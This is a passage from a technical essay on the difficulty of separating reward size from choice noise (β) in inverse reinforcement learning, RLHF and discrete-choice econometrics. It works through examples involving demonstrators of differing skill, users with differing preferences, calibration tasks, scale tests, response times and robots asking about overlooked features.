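The table gives the loss and the bound for g = 1 and $\hat\beta = 1$.

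| True β | Loss per choice | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.028 | 0.049 |
| 1.1 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| 1.2 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.049 |

Doubling a small error in β roughly quadruples the loss. So a 10% error causes almost no loss, and a 50% error causes about 20 to 30 times as much.

More demonstrations reduce the sampling error but don't remove this loss, because they only bring the learner closer to the rescaled reward. Villin and colleagues show that the total loss is at most a constant times the sum of the sampling error and the demonstrator's own loss.

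However, what counts as a loss depends on the entropy bonus. With a true β of 1.5, the demonstrator picks the better option 82% of the time, but the learner's objective is highest at 73% because it gives variety more weight than the demonstrator does. Measured by reward alone, copying the demonstrator is better than picking the better option 73% of the time. A learner that always took the best option under the inferred reward would lose no reward at any positive β. The bound therefore applies to learners that should vary their behavior, or must for practical reasons.

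The proof also requires the rescaled reward to stay close to the true one, and the permitted distance shrinks quickly as tasks get longer. In the single choice above, β may differ from $\hat\beta$ by up to 50%. It may differ by only 0.9% in a ten-step task with $\hat\beta = 1$, reward weights of length 1, features of length at most 1, and demonstrations that can identify the whole reward. The result gives no guarantee for larger errors in long tasks.

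### When the demonstrators differ in skill

An analyst with several demonstrators may assign β in advance, high for experts and low for beginners. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example where this leads to the wrong reward.

There are two actions, and action 1 is better. One good demonstrator chooses it 95% of the time. A number m of bad demonstrators always choose action 2. The analyst sets β to 5 for the good demonstrator and 0.1 for each bad one, and fits a single reward to all of them. Write Δ for the reward of action 1 minus that of action 2. At Δ = 0, the average log-likelihood, summed over demonstrators, has the slope

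$$5 \times (0.95 - 0.5) - m \times 0.1 \times 0.5$$

Near zero, then, each person has a vote weighted by their β. The good demonstrator's vote has a weight of 2.25 and each bad demonstrator's has a weight of 0.05, so more than 45 bad demonstrators make the slope negative and the analyst infers that action 2 is better. With about 90, the analyst infers that action 2 is better by 0.5, which is half the largest gap the method allows.

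The bad demonstrators in this example don't follow a softmax rule with any positive β. If they did, they would choose action 1 more than half the time, and adding more of them would support the correct answer. So the example shows that a low β poorly describes people who are consistently wrong. It doesn't show that misjudging the size of a positive β reverses the inferred preference between two actions.

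Estimating each person's β from the same data would make things worse. Suppose there is one good demonstrator and just one bad one. If action 2 is better, a very high β explains the bad demonstrator's choices perfectly, and the good one is modeled as random, with a β of zero. If action 1 is better, the bad demonstrator is modeled as random instead, but the good one's 5% of mistakes still lower the likelihood. The likelihood is therefore higher if action 2 is better, because the bad demonstrator is more consistent.

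Kim and colleagues avoid choice probabilities, and so replace the assumption about β with one about reward lost. The analyst sets a limit on how much reward each demonstrator loses, and keeps every reward function consistent with all the limits. If the good demonstrator loses at most 0.05, the reward for action 2 can be higher by at most 0.053, however many bad demonstrators there are. A reward that makes the actions equal still satisfies the limits, so the method needs some other way to exclude it. The limits are also meaningful only because the method fixes the size of the reward, by requiring its entries to be nonnegative and sum to 1.

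Kim and colleagues report that their method did better than a maximum-entropy baseline when they trained a small language model to solve arithmetic problems with tools. The five simulated demonstrators had different specialties, but the baseline's β was 1, so this test doesn't measure the effect of assigning unequal values of β.

### When users want different things

Gölz and colleagues study people who differ in their preferences rather than their skill. Each user's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1. With this range fixed, β determines how often a user picks an answer worth 1 over one worth 0. If utilities ranged from 0 to 2, the same behavior would imply half the β.

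The unavoidable loss in their bound is a factor of 5 at β = 10 when each user makes one comparison, and an example shows where it comes from. Suppose 4.8% of users get a utility of 1 from answer A and 0 from every other answer, while the remaining 95.2% get 0 from A and 0.01 from every other answer. At β = 10, the minority almost always choose A and the majority choose against it 52.5% of the time, so A wins 50% of its comparisons overall. Every user values the other answers equally, so comparisons between them also split evenly.

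The zero reward fits these comparisons perfectly, even though A's average utility is 0.048, about five times the 0.0095 of every other answer. The minority's preference is 100 times as strong as the majority's, but the probability of a vote can't exceed 100%, so the minority's votes reflect only a small part of that strength.

A better estimate of β would not solve this problem. Gölz and colleagues note that if all users had the same utilities, the loss would disappear with enough comparisons. The analyst could then pick the best answer without knowing β. In their model, all the loss that remains with unlimited data comes from differences between users' utilities.

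Differences in β alone would not make the ranking wrong if careful and careless users see the same mix of pairs. An answer with higher utility would then win more often against every alternative, so ranking answers by their share of wins would give the correct order. In the earlier example, the hurried judges reversed a ranking only because the two groups compared different pairs.

When users do disagree, β still affects how much information gets lost. At low β, the chance of choosing an answer rises almost in proportion to the difference in utility, so the share of wins is close to a fair average of everyone's preferences. At high β, the share of wins mostly reflects how many users prefer each answer, not how strongly they prefer it. With unlimited data, noisier users therefore make the average easier to recover.

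The size of the loss also depends on the method. Nash learning from human feedback looks for a model whose answers no other permitted model can beat more than half the time. Gölz and colleagues prove that this method achieves the best possible guarantee, a factor of 5 at β = 10. For standard RLHF without a KL penalty, they prove only that the factor is more than 5 and at most 25.

RLHF can do much worse when there is a limit on how far the model may move from its reference. Suppose that at β = 10, 9,998 out of 10,000 users get 0.1 from answer A, nothing from B and 1 from C. The other two get 1 from B and nothing from A or C. If users almost always compare A and B with C rather than with each other, B wins slightly more often than A, because those two users choose it nearly every time. RLHF therefore gives B a higher reward than A. If the reference model almost never produces C and the limit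 prevents it from learning to, training shifts the model toward B, although A is worth about 500 times as much on average.

This is a worst case and would be hard to encounter in practice. B beats C in about 2.5 of every 10,000 comparisons and A beats C in about 2.2, so the developer would need nearly four million comparisons of each kind before the difference reached two standard errors. Direct comparisons between A and B would reveal the majority's preference much sooner.

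## What evidence can tell reward size from noise?

To avoid these mistakes, an analyst needs to know how random the demonstrator's choices are, and more records of the same kind don't show this. With 1,000 trips instead of 100, the standard error of the commuter's β(R(A) − R(B)) falls from 0.25 to 0.08, but the analyst still can't separate β from the reward difference. New environments can show what the commuter wants, as moving the bakery did, but every choice there also depends on β times the reward.

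The analyst therefore needs another kind of evidence, such as prices, response times, or choices with a known reward. Each requires its own assumption, which replaces the assumed β.

### A formula that separates them by accident

Sometimes a program reports separate values for β and the reward even though it has seen only ordinary demonstrations. The reason may be an inconsistent formula. In the maximum-entropy model, the weight on entropy is 1/β, so the value of a state is

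$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[Q(s,a) - \frac{1}{\beta}\log \pi(a \mid s)\Big]$$

Ghosal and colleagues print a different formula in their model of demonstrations. Their policy is a softmax of βQ, but their value is

$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\big[Q(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\big]$$

Here β changes the policy while the entropy weight stays at 1. If we double every reward and halve β, the reward part of V doubles but the entropy part doesn't, so the predicted choices change.

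In the example of the person who can stop, or continue and then go left or right, suppose the analyst knows that stopping and going right are worth 0 and wants to find the reward g for going left. After continuing, the person goes left 80% of the time, so βg is 1.386. Continuing is worth 0.8g plus 0.5 times the entropy weight, and the log-odds of continuing are β times that value.

| β | Chance of continuing, entropy weight 1/β | Chance of continuing, entropy weight 1 |
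|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 83% | 76% |
| 1 | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 83% | 97% |

Under the consistent formula, the person continues 83% of the time at every β, so the analyst learns nothing about β. Fixing the entropy weight at 1 makes the predicted rate depend on β, so the fit returns a definite estimate of β. But if the person follows the consistent model, that estimate is always 1, whether their true β is 0.1 or 5. The entropy weight has units of reward, so setting it to 1 amounts to assuming a temperature.

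The formula may be a misprint, and it probably matters little for the results of Ghosal and colleagues. Their candidate rewards all have length 1, so β has a definite value anyway, and their formulas for comparisons and emergency stops contain no entropy term. An analyst can check any program for this problem by doubling the rewards, halving β and seeing whether the predicted probabilities change. If they change, something in the program has fixed the scale.

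### Giving people a known reward

Ghosal and colleagues propose measuring β directly. The analyst asks a person to pursue a known calibration reward r′. If the person chooses $c_k$ from the set of options $C_k$ in task k, the estimate is

$$\hat\beta = \arg\max_{\beta} \sum_k \Big[\beta\, r'(c_k) - \log \sum_{c \in C_k} e^{\beta r'(c)}\Big]$$

This is the usual log-likelihood with the reward known and β unknown. (The paper prints r in this formula, but its text makes clear that r′ is meant.) Setting the derivative to zero gives

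$$\sum_k r'(c_k) = \sum_k \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\big[r'(c)\big]$$

so the fitted β is the one at which the model would earn, on average, as much calibration reward as the person did.

Suppose the commuter plays a game in which one button always gives 1 point more than the other, and presses the better button 70% of the time. Then $\hat\beta$ is log(7/3), or 0.85 per point. The analyst uses this value for the trips, divides 1.386 by 0.85 and concludes that route A is worth 1.6 points more than route B.

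This calibration assumes that β is the same in the game and on the road. If the commuter is only half as careful when choosing a route, the true gap is 3.3 points. It also assumes that the commuter values points as much as the instructions specify. Someone who values each point half as much will make more mistakes in the game, which halves the fitted β and doubles the inferred gap between the routes. Calibration therefore measures only how much the commuter wants route A relative to a point, because choices in the game, like the trips, don't reveal whether mistakes come from low motivation or a lack of care.

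Participants in the user study by Ghosal and colleagues received $20 an hour regardless of their scores. This didn't undermine the test, because the calibration rewards and the reward treated as unknown were all point schemes on the same screen, with the same controls. The study supports carrying β from one such scheme to another, but it doesn't show that β carries over from a game to what people want for themselves.

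Calibration tasks must also be hard enough for people to make mistakes. Someone who answers every question correctly has an infinite $\hat\beta$, for the same reason that the error-free commuter had an infinite reward gap. Small samples also give rough estimates. With 20 presses in the button game, the standard error of $\hat\beta$ would be about 0.5, more than half the estimate. Ghosal and colleagues simulated 20 pieces of feedback of each type, five for each of four known rewards. They report average errors of only 0.05 to 0.06, but their tasks were richer than pressing a button, and a single demonstration contains many choices.

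Ghosal and colleagues have their own doubts about the method, which they say they chose for simplicity. They note that it assumes one can "incept" a reward function into a person's head. They cite a driving-simulator study in which this kind of calibration worked, but expect it to be difficult elsewhere.

They also suggest fitting β to choices with an unknown reward by averaging the likelihood over all candidate rewards. That works when the candidates have a fixed length. If they instead have a prior of width σ, the averaged likelihood depends only on the product βσ, so the estimate of β would depend on the analyst's choice of σ.

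### Two groups with the same tastes

Economists have faced this problem for decades in discrete-choice analysis, the study of how people choose among options such as travel routes or medical treatments. They usually describe each option by its attributes and estimate a coefficient for each attribute. Each coefficient is β times the taste for that attribute, which is the reward for one more unit of it.

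In 1993, Swait and Louviere pointed out that coefficients from two data sets can differ simply because the amount of noise differs. This could happen if one group of commuters answered a survey at home and another answered it on a phone at a loud bus stop.

| Coefficient | At home | At the bus stop |
|---|---|---|
| One more minute | −0.10 | −0.05 |
| One more dollar of toll | −0.40 | −0.20 |

The coefficients for time and money are both half as large at the bus stop. This could mean that people there care less about both, but it is also what we would expect if everyone has the same tastes and the bus stop halves β. If only the coefficient for time had halved, noise alone could not explain the difference.

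*Discrete choice models* (Davis, Burton and Kragt, 2016) sets out the steps of a test based on this idea. The analyst fits a separate model to each group, then a single set of coefficients to both groups, and then a single set again, this time multiplied by a free factor in one of the groups. If the model with the free factor fits almost as well as the separate models, and the model without it fits much worse, analysts usually conclude that the groups share their tastes but differ in noise.

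With K coefficients, the separate models have 2K free parameters and the model with the factor has K + 1. If the groups share their tastes, twice the difference in log-likelihood therefore follows, in large samples, a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. For the two coefficients above, the analyst rejects shared tastes at the 5% level if this statistic exceeds 3.84. With a single coefficient, no test is possible, because some factor always turns one group's estimate into the other's if both have the same sign.

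The test would help with the careful and hurried judges, who produced a false ranking because they compared different pairs of answers. If both groups compared all three answers, A and C would lead B by 1 and 1.5 among the careful judges, and by 0.5 and 0.75 among the hurried judges. Both of the hurried judges' gaps are half the careful judges' gaps, so a single factor explains the differences, and the pooled model ranks C first.

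The factor measures only relative noise: β at the bus stop is half of β at home, but neither value is known. Even this holds only if the groups' tastes have the same size as well as the same proportions. People at the bus stop who chose just as carefully but cared half as much about both time and money would produce the same table.

Davis and colleagues warn of a more extreme case, in which one group chooses at random. Its coefficients are all zero, and multiplying the other group's coefficients by zero gives the same result. The test will therefore usually accept that the two groups share the same tastes and that the random group is merely very noisy. This error occurred in the paper's simulations, which paired a group with real preferences and a group choosing at random.

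They also give a real example, a survey of 318 people about how to compensate for damage to marine wildlife. They picked out 68 who appeared to have chosen at random and asked whether an analyst would wrongly class them with the rest. They recommend that analysts report the factor and the rescaled coefficients for every group, so that readers can see when a group's supposed preferences are close to zero.

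### What a toll reveals

A ratio of two coefficients doesn't depend on β, because β multiplies both and cancels. If the coefficient for a minute is −0.10 and the coefficient for a dollar is −0.40, a commuter will pay 25 cents to save a minute. Economists call this ratio willingness to pay. At the bus stop, the coefficients are −0.05 and −0.20, so the ratio is the same.

The analyst can use it on the original commuter by putting a toll on route A.

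| Toll on route A | Share of A | Share of A if the commuter were twice as noisy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 67% |
| $1 | 67% | 59% |
| $2 | 50% | 50% |

When the toll on route A is $2, the commuter takes each route half the time, so route A must be worth $2 more than route B before the toll. Doubling the noise makes the shares less sensitive to the toll but doesn't change the toll at which they are equal.

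If the analyst measures reward in dollars, β also has a definite value of 0.69 per dollar, because the log-odds of route A fall by 0.69 for every dollar of toll. This replaces the assumption of a fixed temperature with the assumption that a dollar is always worth one unit of reward. That is reasonable for one person and small sums, but much less so for comparing Ana with Ben when they disagree about dinner, since a dollar may matter far more to one of them than to the other.

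Hess and Train (2017) caution in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models* that willingness to pay is a simple ratio only if reward falls linearly with price, and that its average over a population can be undefined. If the price coefficient is modeled as normally distributed across people, some values lie arbitrarily close to zero, and dividing by them gives enormous amounts.

Models written directly in terms of willingness to pay still have a noise scale, and Hess and Train also correct some researchers' belief that they don't. Such a model measures everything in dollars, including the noise. For the commuter, the random error in comparing the two routes has a standard deviation of about $2.60.

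### Do some people choose more randomly than others?

Economists have also tried to measure how noise differs between individuals. The usual model of varied tastes, mixed logit, typically draws each person's coefficients from a normal distribution. In *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, Fiebig, Keane and colleagues (2007) argue that much of the variation is simpler, with all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together because some people choose more randomly than others. Their model gives each person a factor that multiplies every coefficient, and it also allows for separate differences in taste.

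Fiebig and colleagues compared the models on ten sets of survey data about medical procedures, mobile phones, pizza delivery, holidays and charge cards. A model with the personal factor scored best in all ten by two standard measures that penalize extra parameters. It better described people who nearly always decided by one attribute and people whose answers looked almost random. The factor alone accounted for more of the improvement in fit in the surveys on medicine and phones than in the others. They tentatively suggest that differences in noise matter more when the options are complex.

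In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose reply that such results show only that the new models allow more flexible distributions. A person with large coefficients may choose carefully or may want everything more. Fiebig and colleagues acknowledge in their introduction that choices can't distinguish these descriptions.

A short calculation shows what the disagreement is about. Write $b_{n1}$ and $b_{n2}$ for person n's coefficients on two attributes, $\beta_n$ for their inverse temperature and $w_{n1}$, $w_{n2}$ for their tastes, all positive. If $\beta_n$ is independent of the tastes, then

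$$\mathrm{Cov}(\log b_{n1}, \log b_{n2}) = \mathrm{Var}(\log \beta_n) + \mathrm{Cov}(\log w_{n1}, \log w_{n2})$$

Suppose the left-hand side is 0.3. The variance in noise might be 0.3, with unrelated tastes. People might all be equally noisy and have related tastes. Or the variance in noise might be 0.5, with a covariance of −0.2 between tastes. An analyst who assumes unrelated tastes will report 0.3 as the variance in noise, but that figure comes from the assumption.

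Tastes for different attributes are often correlated. Hess and Train give the example of efficient appliances, where buyers who respond strongly to rebates also tend to respond strongly to cheap financing. They point out that the model of Fiebig and colleagues, as researchers usually apply it, has a single number for all such correlations. With ten attributes, an unrestricted model has 45 correlations. The single number reflects as many of them as one number can, whatever their cause, so a significant estimate doesn't show that people differ in noise.

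Hess and Train are right about what the data can identify, though the simpler model may still be useful. If ten people's coefficients rise and fall together, one number predicts their choices about as well as 45 numbers do and needs less data. Why the coefficients move together matters when adding up rewards across people, as with Ana and Ben's dinner.

Hess and Rose say an analyst can separate reward size from noise only by linking noise to something measurable about the person or the task, or by adding a separate measurement that depends on noise. For example, an analyst could give randomly selected people only five seconds to answer. If haste makes their choices noisier without changing what they want, the fall in their coefficients measures the fall in β.

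### How long people take to answer

Response times are a natural candidate for such a measurement. People tend to answer quickly when they strongly prefer one option, and they can also trade speed for accuracy. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions, evidence for A over B builds up at an average speed v with random fluctuations. The person chooses A when the total reaches a, and B when it reaches −a. If the fluctuations have a variance of 1 per second, then

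$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av}}, \qquad \text{mean time} = \frac{a}{v}\tanh(av)$$

The speed v grows with the reward gap, and the threshold a measures how cautious the person is. Choice probabilities depend only on the product av, so choices alone can't separate v from a, but the mean decision time also depends on a/v.

| Caution a | Speed v | Share of A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 80% | 0.9 seconds |
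| 2 | 0.35 | 80% | 3.5 seconds |

Two people whose choices both split 80–20 can therefore have different strengths of preference, and we can distinguish them by timing their choices. The quicker person has the stronger preference, and the slower one reaches the same split by being more careful.

This works only for the part of β that comes from caution. If a person is tired and the fluctuations in their evidence double, the model predicts the same choices and times as for a fresh person with half the speed and half the caution, so tiredness looks like a weaker preference. The analyst has to assume that a given reward gap always produces evidence of the same quality. Reading time also complicates the inference by adding seconds unrelated to preference.

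The method of Kaufmann and colleagues, called ResponseRank, relies on a weaker assumption. It requires only that faster answers indicate stronger preferences within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by one annotator. The program sorts each group by response time and fits rewards that make both the choices and this order probable. For two comparisons, write $d_1$ for the reward gap in favor of the chosen item in the faster answer and $d_2$ for the gap in the slower one. The likelihood is

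$$\frac{e^{d_1}}{e^{d_1}+e^{d_2}+1} \cdot \frac{e^{d_2}}{e^{d_2}+1}$$

The right-hand fraction is the Bradley-Terry probability of the slower choice. The left-hand fraction is larger when $d_1$ exceeds $d_2$. If a group has only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

ResponseRank can improve the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards, but it doesn't determine their overall size. It again exponentiates the rewards with the noise scale set to 1. Kaufmann and colleagues also introduce a score for how well a model learns the distances between rewards, but multiplying all the rewards by a positive number doesn't change this score.

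An ordering of gaps also doesn't determine how much larger one gap is than another. Suppose a person always prefers A to B and B to C, and chooses faster between A and B. By the margin argument used earlier for unanimous choices, a long training run would tend toward a gap between A and B twice as large as the gap between B and C, whatever the true ratio.

In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61% to 83% as much data. A competing method that converted response times directly into reward gaps failed because the simulated annotators worked at different speeds. Shuffling the response times made ResponseRank clearly worse, so the times provided useful information.

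Kaufmann and colleagues trained reward models on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. Real response times gave poor results, even when the program compared each annotator's times only with one another. They suspect the recorded times included other work, because the annotators also had to rate and justify their choices. Asking annotators whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy on a separate benchmark, RewardBench 2, by 0.6 percentage points, which was not significant.

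Agreement among the four annotators who judged each pair was the signal that worked, raising the reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points. But agreement is calculated from their choices, so it can't separate strong preferences from low noise.

### Pointing out what someone overlooked

The models so far give each person one β for everything they care about, but people can attend closely to one thing and forget another. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone showing a robot how to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright but passes a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

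Merker and colleagues give each feature its own inverse temperature. If $\phi_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature i along a trajectory τ and $\theta_i$ is its reward weight, then

$$P(\tau) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_i \beta_i\, \theta_i\, \phi_i(\tau)\Big)$$

Demonstrations reveal only each product $\beta_i\theta_i$. A product of zero can mean that the person is indifferent to the feature or that they ignored it.

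In this model, even estimates of willingness to pay are no longer reliable. If commuters pay only half as much attention to tolls as to travel time, the coefficient for a dollar falls from −0.40 to −0.20 while the coefficient for a minute stays at −0.10. They then appear willing to pay 50 cents, rather than 25, to save a minute.

Merker and colleagues try to resolve the ambiguity by asking for more demonstrations. Their program picks out features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people tend to keep a feature steady when they are attending to it. It uses simulated demonstrators, who attend to some features and ignore others, to judge how much variation counts as a lot. The robot then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, and the person demonstrates the task again with this in mind. If they now keep well away from the laptop,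 they probably cared about that distance all along.

The method assumes that the robot's remark changes what people attend to and not what they want. This could fail if people take the remark as a hint that they ought to care about the features it names. The program also needs values for the inverse temperatures, β. It assigns a high β to the named features in the new demonstrations and a low β to the others, and does the reverse for the original demonstrations. Merker and colleagues chose the high and low values by tuning them on simulated people, so the size of the inferred weights still depends on those choices.

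In simulations with a robot arm, the simulated people followed the assumed model exactly. They first gave ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features. Asking about the features the program had flagged then led to better rewards than asking about random features, usually after only a few more demonstrations.

Twelve people then taught a real robot. They gave some demonstrations after an explanation that named the neglected feature, some after a display of what the robot had learned so far, and some after a plain request. On a normalized scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the explanations but got worse by 0.016 after the displays and 0.018 after the plain requests.

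However, only the analysis of the explanation condition used feature-specific values of β. When Merker and colleagues used these values for all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Without these values, the reward got worse by 0.017 even with explanations. Most of the measured benefit therefore came from the assigned values of β. The explanations still had some effect on behavior, since people reported concentrating on the named feature and became less consistent on the others.

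The study also could not test whether the method recognizes when a person really doesn't care about a feature. Merker and colleagues told every participant to care about all four features. In simulations with irrelevant objects, a language model removed the features it classified as unimportant before the robot asked about any. They suggest that a future version could name the uncertain features and ask people whether those features matter before requesting new demonstrations.
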